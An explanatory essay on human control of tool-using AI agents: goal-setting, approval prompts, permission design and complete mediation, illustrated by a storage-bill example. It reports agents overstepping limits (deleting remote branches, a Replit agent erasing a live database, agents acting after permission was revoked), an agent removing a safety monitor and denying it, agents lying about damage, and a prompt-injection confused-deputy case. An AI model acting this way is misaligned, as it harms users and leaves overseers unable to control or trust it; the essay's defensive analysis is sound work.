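# Human goal-setting, action approval and tool limits as means of controlling AI agents

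## What a tool-using agent is and how human authorisation is meant to control it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until it has finished its task. The model itself produces only text. It can act because ordinary software connects it to tools, which are external functions that read, compute, send or change something. Agents now write and run code, fill in web forms, edit spreadsheets and query company databases. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public code repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

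An agent's wrong action has already changed something by the time anyone reads about it, so a person can't simply discard it like a wrong answer. One proposal for controlling agents therefore has humans set the agent's goal, approve its actions before it takes them, and decide whether to grant it new tools. Authorisation means a human's grant of permission, whether given in advance as a rule or case by case as an approval.

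### The agent loop

Suppose a firm pays $50,000 a month for cloud storage and tells an agent to cut the bill to $40,000. The agent has three tools, one each for reading bills, listing files and deleting files. The $40,000 target is the goal. The firm also sets a limit, which is a rule on how the agent may pursue the goal. The agent must not delete files under legal hold, which the firm has to preserve for a court case.

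The run starts when the harness, the ordinary software around the model, assembles the context, which is the text the model can see when it chooses its next action. Anthropic says that the context in its coding agent, Claude Code, initially contains the user's request, the standing instructions, a description of the tools and any earlier conversation. The model then produces output. If the output contains a tool call, a request to use one tool with particular inputs, the harness checks the call against its permission rules, runs it if they allow it, and adds the result to the context. Then it queries the model again. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, each new prompt contains the whole previous prompt, followed by the latest tool call and its result, as Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). The loop stops when the model answers with a message and no tool call.

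For the storage bill, this might take four rounds. First the model outputs a request for the latest bill, which shows that old backups cost $11,000 a month. It then requests a list of those backups, and after that it requests their deletion. When the deletion tool returns a success message, the model writes in a closing note that the bill will fall to $39,000. Real tasks can take many more rounds. Bolin writes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to a single user message.

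The model only outputs text requesting a deletion, and the harness deletes the files. Human approval is technically possible because the harness can check a request before carrying it out. A refusal does not end the run, though. According to Anthropic, the rejection goes back to the model in place of the tool's result, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. If an employee refuses to let the backups be deleted, the next request may be to delete something else.

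A limit on an agent can be an instruction to the model or a restriction that software enforces. Bolin writes that Codex places a message in the context describing which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask the user. Such a message works only if the model acts on it. A sandbox, an enclosure that the computer's operating system enforces, blocks a forbidden write whatever the context contains. But Codex's sandbox covers only the command-line tool that comes with Codex, and tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own restrictions. The firm's legal-hold rule could likewise be a sentence in the context or, for far stronger protection, a setting in the storage service that makes held files impossible to delete.

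### Where a human can enter the loop

People have the most choice before the loop begins, when they write the goal, pick the tools and set rules that automatically allow or deny certain calls. Claude Code also accepts caps on the number of rounds and on spending. It checks spending against the cap only after each model response arrives, so the last response can push the total slightly over.

A human can also intervene after the agent has made a plan but before it has changed anything. In Claude Code's plan mode, as Anthropic describes it, the agent explores and writes down what it proposes to do, and in most sessions it cannot edit the user's source files until the user approves. A human can also intervene at each tool call. In Manual mode, Claude Code stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. It first checks for deny rules, which block a call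 in every mode, then for rules that allow the call, and it asks a person only if no rule covers it. Users of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's product for browsing and office work, can interrupt a task while it is under way. After the task, they can read the record and undo whatever is still reversible.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes Codex's sandbox, which determines what it can technically do, from its approval policy, which determines when it must stop and ask. In the standard preset, Codex edits files and runs commands inside the working folder without asking, but asks the user before editing files elsewhere or using the network. It also always asks before calling an outside tool labelled "destructive". Whether an employee of the storage firm sees a request to delete the backups would therefore depend partly on how the deletion tool's maker had labelled it.

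In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code. In this mode, a second model reviews proposed actions instead of the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives as one reason that reviewers pay less attention as requests accumulate, which others call approval fatigue. Claude Code still prompts the user when the second model has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and whenever a rule explicitly requires a prompt.

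### From "tool mode" to the permission prompt

The idea of keeping a machine's calculations apart from its actions is older than language-model agents. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, put it forward while he was assessing the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned that a vastly superhuman AI with the wrong objective would wipe out humanity. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, argued about it in one call and six weeks of emails; Jaan Tallinn was a programmer who supported the institute. Karnofsky's sketch of a program takes a fixed set of possible actions and a fixed body of data *D*. For each action *a* it predicts an outcome *f(a, D)*, scores that outcome with a function *U* built from the user's request, and keeps the best:

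*a\** = the action *a* that maximises *U(f(a, D))*

The last line of the program reports *a\** to the user. No line carries it out.

A year later, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky developed the sketch into a general distinction between a "tool" and an "agent". Both first calculate the action that would maximise some quantity. The agent then executes the action, while the tool displays it, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. His example was Google Maps, which scores routes and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. He thought that programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all existing software. He also allowed that a tool might have a small set of safe actions for gathering data, and that its makers could drop particular steps of human review once experience showed that the process worked.

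Tallinn objected that the safety of such a system is unstable, because anyone could attach a trivial "master" program that queries the predictor for the best action, carries it out and repeats. Karnofsky granted that this program was probably easy to build but doubted that people would want to use it. His example was Google Maps, which does not drive a car unless someone hooks the car up to it, a step he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person."

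Events have favoured Tallinn on that point. The harness of a present-day agent closely resembles his master program, and companies sell it as a product. The resemblance is in the loop, not in the calculation inside it, because a language model does not score every possible action against an explicit function. Agents still have tool mode's gap between proposal and execution, where a permission prompt can sit, but the human does less. In tool mode a human carries out every action, whereas a prompt lets the software act as soon as a human agrees, and a standing rule lets it act without a prompt. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* attributes such shifts to the competitive advantage of agents.

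Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, still defends the older picture. She argues for a "human-at-the-helm thesis", on which AI is an advanced tool that should stay firmly under human control and serve human purposes, and she rejects the views of AI as a competitor to people or their collaborator. In her account, an agent acts with forethought and intention, and regulates and reflects on its own conduct, which machines cannot currently do. She cites in support the philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas, who want AI systems to be intelligent tools for human flourishing and not proxies for human agency. She also quotes J. C. R. Licklider's 1960 paper on "man-computer symbiosis", which left goals, criteria and evaluation to people and routine work to computers. But she classes his proposal as collaboration, and notes his admission that people might end up in the loop more to help the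 machines than to get help from them.

Margaryan defines "agent" much more strictly than engineers do. Software with none of the features on her list can still delete a firm's files, so her thesis addresses who should be in charge but leaves open how they stay in charge. Surapani and colleagues come closer to specifying this. They say every consequential action should be traceable to a human, stay within what that human actually delegated, and remain open to challenge afterwards. They find that few documented deployments reliably meet all of these conditions from end to end.

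### Five roles for the user

Products differ widely in how much the human does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) sorts agents by the role left to the user, from least to most autonomous.

| User's role | What the user can do | In the storage example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | An employee chooses what to delete and asks the agent for file sizes |
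| Collaborator | Edits the plan, shares out tasks, takes over at any moment | The employee sorts the legal files while the agent sorts the backups |
| Consultant | Gives feedback, pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over | The agent asks which departments still need their backups, then revises its plan |
| Approver | Responds when the agent meets an obstacle or needs sign-off | The agent selects the files and asks for a yes before it deletes them |
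| Observer | Reads the log and can press an emergency off-switch | The employee learns of the deletions from the log |

Feng and colleagues treat the choice among these roles as a design decision separate from how capable the agent is, so even a very capable agent can be designed to stop at every step. They also distinguish autonomy, the extent to which an agent runs without its user, from agency, which depends on the tools it has. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can use only a calculator has a lot of autonomy and little agency. Under the control proposal, requiring approvals reduces autonomy and limiting tools reduces agency.

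A single product can move between roles during one task. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry places the product anywhere from collaborator to approver, because the user can take over the work but the agent sometimes carries on without user feedback. Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI system. This matters for the control proposal because, when a second model reviews Claude Code's actions, that model is the approver and the person who set the task is close to being an observer.

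### The control argument and two senses of "under control"

Stated as an argument, the proposal is that an agent is under human control if five premises are true:

1. The stated goal and limits capture what the human wants.
2. Every consequential action comes before a human who is able to judge it and refuse it.
3. The agent keeps to the goal and limits throughout the task.
4. The agent's abilities grow only by human decision.
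5. These conditions survive the pressure to relax them.

Each premise can fail in the storage example without any malice on the agent's part. The firm wants a lower bill but presumably also wants to keep backups it will need next year, which its instruction doesn't mention (premise 1). An employee who sees a list of 4,000 file names and a yes button can refuse, but may have no way to judge whether to (premise 2). On a long run, the harness may replace older parts of the context with a summary to save space, and Anthropic warns that this can remove specific early instructions, perhaps including the legal-hold sentence (premise 3). If the agent also had a command line, it could write itself a tool that nobody had granted (premise 4). Tallinn predicted in 2011 that rival groups would want to minimise the time their systems spent waiting for the next human interaction (premise 5).

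Tallinn also objected that Karnofsky's scenario required too many conditions to hold at once, and the same objection could be made against the control argument. If each of its five premises independently had a 90 per cent chance of holding, all five would hold only 59 per cent of the time. This calculation probably overstates the danger, because one premise can compensate for the failure of another. For example, an agent that has lost the legal-hold rule does no damage if a competent reviewer refuses the deletion. But this protection is least reliable when a single cause, such as a firm being in a hurry, weakens several premises at once.

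The argument's conclusion depends on what "under control" means. In one sense, an agent is under control if everything it changes falls within a permission that some human gave. In a more demanding sense, it is under control if outcomes remain ones that the human would endorse and can correct. Suppose the employee approves the deletion of the backups, the agent deletes exactly those, and the bill falls to $39,000. A month later, the firm finds that the backups had held the only copy of its old customer records. The agent caused no unauthorised effect, but the firm would not have endorsed the outcome and cannot repair it. Conversely, an agent that removes a duplicate file without asking has overstepped, but the firm may be glad of it and can copy the file back.

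Premises 2, 3 and 4 mostly concern the narrower sense. For the wider sense, the firm also needs premise 1 and a reviewer who understands the consequences of what they approve. Even then, none of the five premises makes a deletion reversible. Surapani and colleagues require a right to contest an action afterwards, which would help the storage firm hold someone responsible for the lost records but would not restore them.

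## What a human fixes, and leaves open, by setting an agent's goal

The first premise of the control argument is that the stated goal and limits capture what the human wants. The goal is the result a human asks the agent to bring about. The agent uses individual tool calls to reach sub-goals, the intermediate results it aims at because they lead to the goal. In the storage example, the firm chose one goal, a bill of $40,000, and one limit, the legal hold. The agent chose to start with the largest saving, to treat old backups as waste, and to delete them when it could have moved them to cheaper storage. The firm stated none of these choices, but they decided what happened to its customer records.

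The firm could choose more of the sub-goals itself, but then it would be doing work it wanted to delegate. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the company's public rules for how its models should behave, proposes a compromise. The user and agent first agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers the sub-goals the agent may pursue, the side effects the user will accept, and the points at which the agent must stop and ask. In one example, a user requests a business trip to London on certain dates with a hotel near Canary Wharf. Before booking, the agent proposes non-stop flights, a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, none of which the user had mentioned. A user who agrees has authorised sub-goals and limits that the agent drafted.

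### Why no instruction lists every limit

If the firm tries to write down everything it cares about, it faces a problem that economists and legal scholars know from contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies their analysis to AI. A contract that perfectly aligned a worker with an employer would specify what the worker receives for every action in every situation. Such contracts are routinely impossible to write because people can't foresee every situation, drafting takes time and money, and some conditions are too hard to describe clearly or to verify afterwards. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to renegotiate when they know more. Even a contract that looks complete, such as one for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200, doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

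Incomplete contracts still work because shared norms fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take up an example from earlier safety research, in which a robot earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't account for vases. A person paid by the box walks around the vase, although her contract doesn't mention vases either. She knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose the job or damage her reputation, and she would probably feel guilty. Her contract has an implied term about vases, which both sides can rely on without having thought about vases.

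The paper is about reward functions, the numerical scores used to train a system, and its example robot knows nothing about people. Today's language models have learned a great deal about human norms from text. Most would probably answer correctly if asked whether a hired mover should break a vase, so the example overstates the current problem. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call for agents that can both predict what a community would condemn and give that prediction weight when choosing an action. An agent could predict the condemnation correctly and still give it too little weight.

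The agent could also lack local facts. A mover carrying urgent medical equipment should perhaps let the vase break, unless the patients hold it sacred. A storage agent may know that firms usually keep customer records, but not that this firm's only copy is in the old backups. A general limit such as "change as little as possible" doesn't help much, because moving the boxes is a change and the agent still has to work out which changes matter.

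### Four causes of dangerous actions

Gaps in instructions explain only some of the harm an agent can do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- **Overeagerness.** The agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve.
- **Honest mistake.** The agent misjudges what its action will affect, for example by taking a shared resource for a test copy.
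- **Planted instructions.** Text that an attacker has hidden in a file, web page or tool result diverts the agent to the attacker's task. Engineers call this prompt injection.
- **A goal of its own.** The agent pursues something that nobody asked for.

In a case that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, and remote branches sit on a server, where colleagues may depend on them. The agent listed the remote branches, selected some by a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Anthropic classes the deletion of remote branches as overeagerness but also says that the agent misinterpreted the instruction, so overeagerness can be hard to distinguish from an honest mistake.

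In the other case, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a computation on a shared cluster of machines. The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic does not say what caused this, but an honest mistake fits best, because the user clearly wanted a job cancelled and the agent guessed which one.

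A better instruction would have helped in both cases. The branch request needed a limit ("only on my machine"), and the job request needed the job's number. Better instructions help much less against an attacker who plants a rival goal in material the agent reads while working. They help least against an agent with a goal of its own, which might follow even a perfect instruction only as long as it suited that goal. So even if the first premise were completely true, two of the four causes would remain largely unaddressed.

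In Anthropic's auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions and treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under this rule, "clean up my branches" does not permit a batch deletion. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model detected the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, one user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent then attempted to force an overwrite of the project's history, which the user had not mentioned.

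### What training adds to the stated goal

An agent may have aims of its own even if people give it all its goals, because the stated goal is only one influence on what it does. Training also gives a model dispositions, tendencies that appear across many tasks whatever goal the user has typed. Developers instil some of these deliberately. For example, OpenAI trains its models to follow its 2025 rules, which forbid a model to pursue its own preservation, the accumulation of computing power or OpenAI's revenue as ends in themselves. A model that has learnt to follow these rules has a disposition that came from humans, though not from the human who set the goal.

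The clearest measurements concern how readily agents ask questions. *LHAW* (2026) gave agents long tasks with incomplete instructions and a simulated user who could supply the missing information. A judging model then assessed the trials in which the agent asked something. It found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked needless questions in 38 per cent of its trials, while Google's Gemini models asked too little in 31 per cent of theirs. These are older models, but the difference between them is hard to attribute to the users' goals.

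Developers can also train agents to judge when a question is worth asking. *CLEAT* (2026) describes one method for doing this. The resulting agent asked before answering on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions, more than agents built with any other method in the comparison.

Asking too little is very different from pursuing a rival goal. When auto mode was new, Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see models pursuing their own goals in practice, though it tests every release for this. More recent disclosures are less reassuring. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The following month, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core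 values* (2026).

An agent might remove a monitor only because the monitor blocks its assigned task, so the incident does not prove that the agent had a separate goal. The denial matters either way, because people who set goals rely on the agent's reports to learn how it pursued them. These disclosures count against the idea that an agent is a neutral instrument for whatever goal it receives, though they don't establish that agents carry projects of their own from one task to the next. Two storage agents with identical instructions could leave the firm with very different backups if one is strongly disposed to finish and the other to ask.

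### Whose goal counts

So far the human has been one person, but several parties have a stake in the storage task. One company trains the model, and another may build the storage agent with it. The firm deploys the agent, an employee types the request, and the backups hold the records of customers who don't know about the agent. OpenAI ranks some of these parties in its Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

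Each rule in the Spec has one of five levels of authority. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes these levels, and the examples in the last column apply them to the storage firm.

| Level | Who can set the rule aside | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody in the conversation | The agent stops when an authorised person tells it to |
| System | Only OpenAI | A rule for one product or age group |
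| Developer | The developer | A default on which storage services the agent may use |
| User | The user, by saying so explicitly | The agent needs specific permission for serious side effects |
| Guideline | Anyone, even implicitly through context | The usual amount of detail in a closing note |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec with the old one and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). In the 2025 version, a developer's instruction outranks a user's, and a later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless someone higher in the hierarchy grants it. In principle, this prevents models from obeying instructions planted in such material, although OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

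The five levels don't include one for a firm that deploys an agent someone else has built. If the storage firm wrote its own application, the legal-hold rule would count as a developer's instruction and outrank an employee's request. If the firm bought the product, the rule would affect the model only if the developer or the employee passed it on. Otherwise, an employee who had never heard of the court case could direct the agent against the firm's interest without breaking the chain of command.

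The customers cannot instruct the agent, but they have some protection. Under the Spec, the model should consider people who appear in the work or rely on its results, and follow the social and professional norms of the setting. As 日本時事新聞 reports, side effects that harm others beyond what social norms allow require "explicit and specific permission". The user gives that permission, and the people who would be harmed have no say in it. OpenAI also moved the rule on side effects from root to user level. Mowshowitz regretted the move, but passed on an AI model's opinion that it changes little in practice because of what users could already authorise. Root-level rules still protect third parties from the most serious harms.

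Even when the parties are ranked, a model must still work out what each of them means. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, but says models also need judgement where instructions don't cover a case. It warns that a model following only the literal words fails in the cases the user did not foresee, and that one that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. The model may therefore point out a consequence the user has overlooked, but it must not treat its prediction of the user's decision as the decision itself.

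In one example in the Spec, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. Ordering it straight away and flatly refusing both violate the Spec. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding. This is close to the agent Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted, which notices implied terms, except that the model asks the human about doubtful ones. This also means the stated goal captures what the human wants only with help from the model's trained judgement, so the first premise depends partly on the dispositions that training produced.

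### How much clarifying questions help

An agent given an incomplete instruction can ask for the missing information, and on average this seems to help. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) tested agents on tasks that required information from a simulated user. In successful runs, the agents asked every question the task called for, and the testers had expected 80 to 91 per cent of the questions they asked. Failed runs scored low on both measures. This is a correlation, and an agent that understands a task well may be better at both asking about it and doing it.

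Asking questions helps an agent much more when its goal is unclear than when its limits are. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimated that receiving the information they asked for would raise agents' success rates by about 15 percentage points for unclear goals, 8 for unclear context and only 3 for unclear limits. Without clarification, success was 12.5 points lower when the goal was left out than when it was stated ambiguously, but with clarification it was an estimated 5 points higher. Leaving out a limit lowered success by 33.7 points relative to stating it ambiguously, and clarification reduced that gap by an estimated 0.1 points.

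These are estimates, not results from runs in which agents received answers, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. A request with no goal is visibly incomplete, which prompts the agent to ask. "Cut the storage bill to $40,000" looks complete without the legal-hold rule, and nothing in it would prompt a question about court cases. The gap that keeps the firm from writing down every limit also keeps the agent from asking about the missing ones. This weakens the control argument, since both the branch case and the lost customer records involved a missing limit, not an unclear goal.

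*Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, treats a question as good if it is relevant to success and a typical user can answer it. An employee who wants a lower bill may not know which backup holds the only copy of a customer table. Agents also phrase questions badly, and their most common fault in the *LHAW* trials was bundling several questions into one. Agents in those trials did not perform as well as they did with complete instructions, even though the simulated user was told to clear up any ambiguity that the original instructions would have resolved. Across all the models, agents were judged to have asked too little in 26 per cent of the trials in which they asked questions, and in 48 per cent of such trials where the task failed.

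Questions take the user's time, so asking more of them is not always better. OpenAI warned in 2025 that asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to confirm everything. An agent has to judge when to ask, and *CLEAT* suggests that training can improve this judgement without making it reliable. Given a mix of vague and complete instructions, the agent it describes was right in about 84 per cent of cases about whether it needed to ask.

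An agent that doesn't know which limits are missing can still prefer actions that someone can undo. Under the 2025 Spec, a model that is unsure of the user's goals should minimise the irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for old promotional emails to be deleted and the model offers to archive them instead. The storage agent could likewise move the backups to a cheaper archive, which would save the customer records even though they never came up in the instructions or in any question. In contract theory terms, archiving keeps renegotiation possible. But if the archive cost $3,000 a month, the bill would fall only to $42,000, and someone at the firm would have to decide whether the remaining $2,000 justified deleting the files.

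## What makes an approval of an action valid

An approval is a decision to allow or refuse one proposed action or plan before the agent carries it out. Suppose a manager at the storage firm decides that the remaining $2,000 does justify deleting the backups, and the agent asks for her approval. Clicking "yes" may not satisfy the control argument's second premise, which requires a human able to judge and refuse the action. She may not know which files the agent plans to delete, and the agent may then delete different ones.

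### Identity, permission and enforcement

Authentication establishes who is making a request. Authorisation determines whether that party may take the requested action, and access control expresses and enforces that decision. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the three because each fails differently. When the agent calls the deletion tool, the storage service checks the agent's credential, a secret key that identifies it. A valid credential shows that the request came from the firm's agent, but not that anyone at the firm wants the backups deleted. The manager's approval supplies the authorisation. If the service deletes files for any valid credential even without her approval, no access control enforces her decision.

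In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database, although its user had repeatedly declared a freeze on changes. Nothing in the software enforced the freeze. According to UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on approvals for AI agents, the same credential gave access to both the test and live systems, and no human saw the exact command before it ran.

### Six conditions for a valid approval

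The purpose of an approval is to let a person prevent an effect they would not accept. Six conditions follow from this:

1. The approval comes before the effect, since nobody can prevent what has already happened.
2. It covers the exact action that then runs, since the person judged that action and no other.
3. It comes from someone entitled to give it, since the agent is borrowing that person's authority.
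4. The person has enough information to judge the consequences.
5. The person can refuse, and a refusal stops the action.
6. It expires, because the facts behind the decision can change.

An approval can come too late or too early. A firm that relies on a log learns of a deletion only after it has happened. Some systems instead ask users to approve a whole tool or account before work begins, when nobody yet knows which calls the agent will make. Surapani and colleagues list both problems among the recurring weaknesses of current systems.

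*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) takes its standard of exactness from European payment rules, under which the code a customer enters is valid only for the amount and payee that the customer sees. Agent products have fallen short of this standard. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something that the approval did not cover, although nothing had changed since the approval. One product, for example, displayed a command but hid some of its arguments, so users approved only part of what ran.

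Kodathala and colleagues also require that an agent be unable to produce an approval, even if an attacker has taken it over. A yes typed into the agent's own chat fails this test, because whoever controls the agent can write there too. A real human approval can also come from the wrong person. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes between the person or institution whose authority the agent uses, the operator who approves its actions, and the people affected. The storage firm's night operator may be able to approve the agent's actions, but the firm's lawyers decide what to keep for the court case, and the customers in the records have no way to approve or reject anything.

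A reviewer can approve an exact request without knowing all of its effects. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) points out that approving a particular command does not settle which files it will delete. For example, "Remove every backup older than a year" is a complete instruction, but the reviewer can't tell from it that one of those backups holds the only customer table. Whether reviewers use the information they get is a separate empirical question.

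An approval is valid only if refusal is a real option. If the agent has already cancelled the contract for the cheaper archive, a manager's refusal may leave the firm worse off than approval would. Software can also refuse on a person's behalf when the person would have preferred to choose. In an example from *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), a personal assistant is securing a rental flat when the letting agency's agent demands the user's complete bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor aborts the deal without offering the user a choice, and the user loses the holding deposit. The user might have negotiated, or given up some privacy to save the money. UT Austin's rule requires the system to stop if nobody answers a request, because an absent operator has not consented.

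The other five flaws in Santos-Grueiro's sample concerned approvals that stayed valid after the facts had changed, for instance after someone had rewritten an approved script. Withdrawn permissions can also remain in an agent's memory, the notes it keeps between tasks. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested agents with such notes. The agents took the unsafe action in 81.0 per cent of trials when no rule in their instructions opposed it, and in 12.9 per cent when a rule prohibited it. The two groups of trials used different scenarios, so the difference between the rates doesn't measure the effect of a rule. But a rule clearly didn't always prevent the action. Agents broke the rule most often in the scenario about deleting backups, in 46.1 per cent of trials. That rule allowed an exception with written approval from the head of information security, and the withdrawn note contained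 a claim to take precedence. Either feature might explain the high rate.

### A sound approval, step by step

UT Austin teaches a sequence for approving actions that addresses most of these failures. With some details from Kodathala and colleagues, it would work like this at the storage firm:

1. The agent prepares the deletion without running it. The request names every file and states the facts on which the decision depends, for instance that no file is under legal hold and that another copy of each exists.
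2. The harness fixes the contents by computing a digest, a short fingerprint of the request. Changing a single file name produces a different digest.
3. The manager decides. The harness shows her the recorded request, not the agent's description of it. It ties her answer to the digest, her identity, an expiry time 15 minutes away and a number that works only once.
4. The harness confirms that nothing has changed. If something has, it stops and prepares a new request.
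5. The deletion runs.
6. The harness records who approved what, and compares the expected effects with what the storage service now contains.

Let *a₀* be the action the manager approved, *a* the action about to run, and *H* the function that computes the digest. Step 4 allows *a* only if *H(a) = H(a₀)*, the approval has not expired, the number is unused, and every recorded fact still holds.

Because something could still change between the check and the deletion, Santos-Grueiro requires the storage service to do both in one indivisible operation. He also requires that all the conditions hold for the same approval. Suppose the manager approves a deletion based on Monday's inventory. On Tuesday the inventory changes, and she approves the deletion again but then withdraws this second approval, while Monday's remains live. If the harness checks separately for a live approval and for one based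 on the current inventory, Monday's approval passes the first check and Tuesday's passes the second. The harness then deletes the files, although no live approval is based on the current inventory.

Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain and OpenHands, two popular frameworks for building agents, ran approved calls without rereading the approval. He also tested whether agents would notice a change on their own, by withdrawing permission midway through each task or changing a fact it depended on. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without valid authority in 25 of 36 runs when it was not told of the change, and in one run when it was. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figures were 30 and 0. When Sonnet had to look up the status of its permission with a tool, it still went ahead in 22 runs. A framework that rechecks the approval itself does not rely on the agent to do so.

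The record in step 6 comes from the storage service because agents can give false accounts of what they did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed reports of agents damaging people's files. In 68 per cent of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11 per cent it lied. The Replit agent falsely told its user that the database could not be restored.

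### Complete mediation and the confused deputy

Even a perfect approval sequence doesn't protect files that the agent can reach by another route. Complete mediation is the principle that software checks every access at the moment of use. Surapani and colleagues trace it to a 1975 computer security paper. They find that a check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass, while a check at the storage service is hard to avoid but often has little information beyond a valid credential. They recommend combining several checks.

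*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proves what complete mediation can guarantee. The proof assumes that a monitor outside the agent's control checks every protected effect, that each request covers everything the action will affect, and that no permission exceeds a ceiling set by a user. Then, with ⊆ meaning "is contained in", every action satisfies

effects ⊆ permissions requested ⊆ permissions held ⊆ the user's ceiling

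Every effect therefore falls within something a user permitted, which is the narrower sense of "under control". The theorem does not show that the action serves the user's intent.

An agent can stay within its permissions and still use them on behalf of the wrong party. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses authority it was given for another purpose. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. If the assistant can also read personnel files and send email, it can comply using the user's authority. The personnel system and the mail server both receive a valid credential, and neither can detect that a stranger's text prompted the assistant's actions.

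To prevent this, Surapani and colleagues prefer tying authority to the task over training a filter to recognise suspicious text. Permission to read this week's calendar doesn't include permission to look up salaries or send email, so the software refuses both calls without judging whether the invitation is malicious. They add that a bare prompt such as "Allow this action?" can put the human in the deputy's position, since the person authorises the action without seeing whose purpose it serves.

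### Why approving every step does not approve the outcome

Suppose a firm keeps two copies of its customer records, A and B. The agent asks to delete A, and the reviewer approves because B will remain. Later the agent asks to delete B. The reviewer sees only this request and an inventory from that morning, which lists both copies, and approves again. Either deletion would be harmless alone, but together they destroy the records. Approval of each step does not amount to approval of the outcome here, because nobody asked the reviewer about deleting both copies.

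In this version, the second approval was invalid because the reviewer lacked a relevant fact. Now suppose both requests arrive together and the reviewer approves them before either runs. Both copies still exist at that point, so each approval is based on accurate information. Santos-Grueiro's method would still save the records, but only if someone had thought to have the harness store "another copy exists" as a fact on which each approval depends. The recheck would then fail for the second deletion.

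A reviewer who judges each request without regard to the others must either block some harmless combinations or let a harmful one through, however strict the reviewer is. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a proof about two-part programs that carries over to this case. Suppose two files are each stored as two copies. Deleting the first copy of file 1 and the second copy of file 2 is safe, so a reviewer who wants to permit every safe pair must allow both deletions. For the same reason, the reviewer must allow deletion of the second copy of file 1 and the first copy of file 2. Both copies of file 1 can then be deleted. Most of the 15 production systems surveyed in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ask about one command or call at a time.

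When a rule limits totals, the reviewer does not have to keep track of earlier actions. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a language for writing permissions that an agent uses up. The storage firm could grant one permission to delete "A or B", valid for a single use. The agent may try to delete either copy, but the attempt uses up the permission even if it fails, and the software then refuses to delete the other. Somebody still has to know that A and B are copies of the same records and write the permission to cover both. If an administrator later raised the limit from one use to two, every task that worked before would still work, but the agent could delete both copies and the records would be lost.

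Limits on totals also help when harm builds up gradually. The firm might be able to spare any one of its 365 daily backups, but not all of them. A reviewer might never find an obvious point at which to refuse, even knowing the exact state of the archive at every step, but a cap of 50 deletions provides one. *AGATE* (2026) describes permissions with an expiry date, a maximum number of uses, and limits on the amount per call and in total. If the software can't determine the amount of a request, the permission doesn't cover it.

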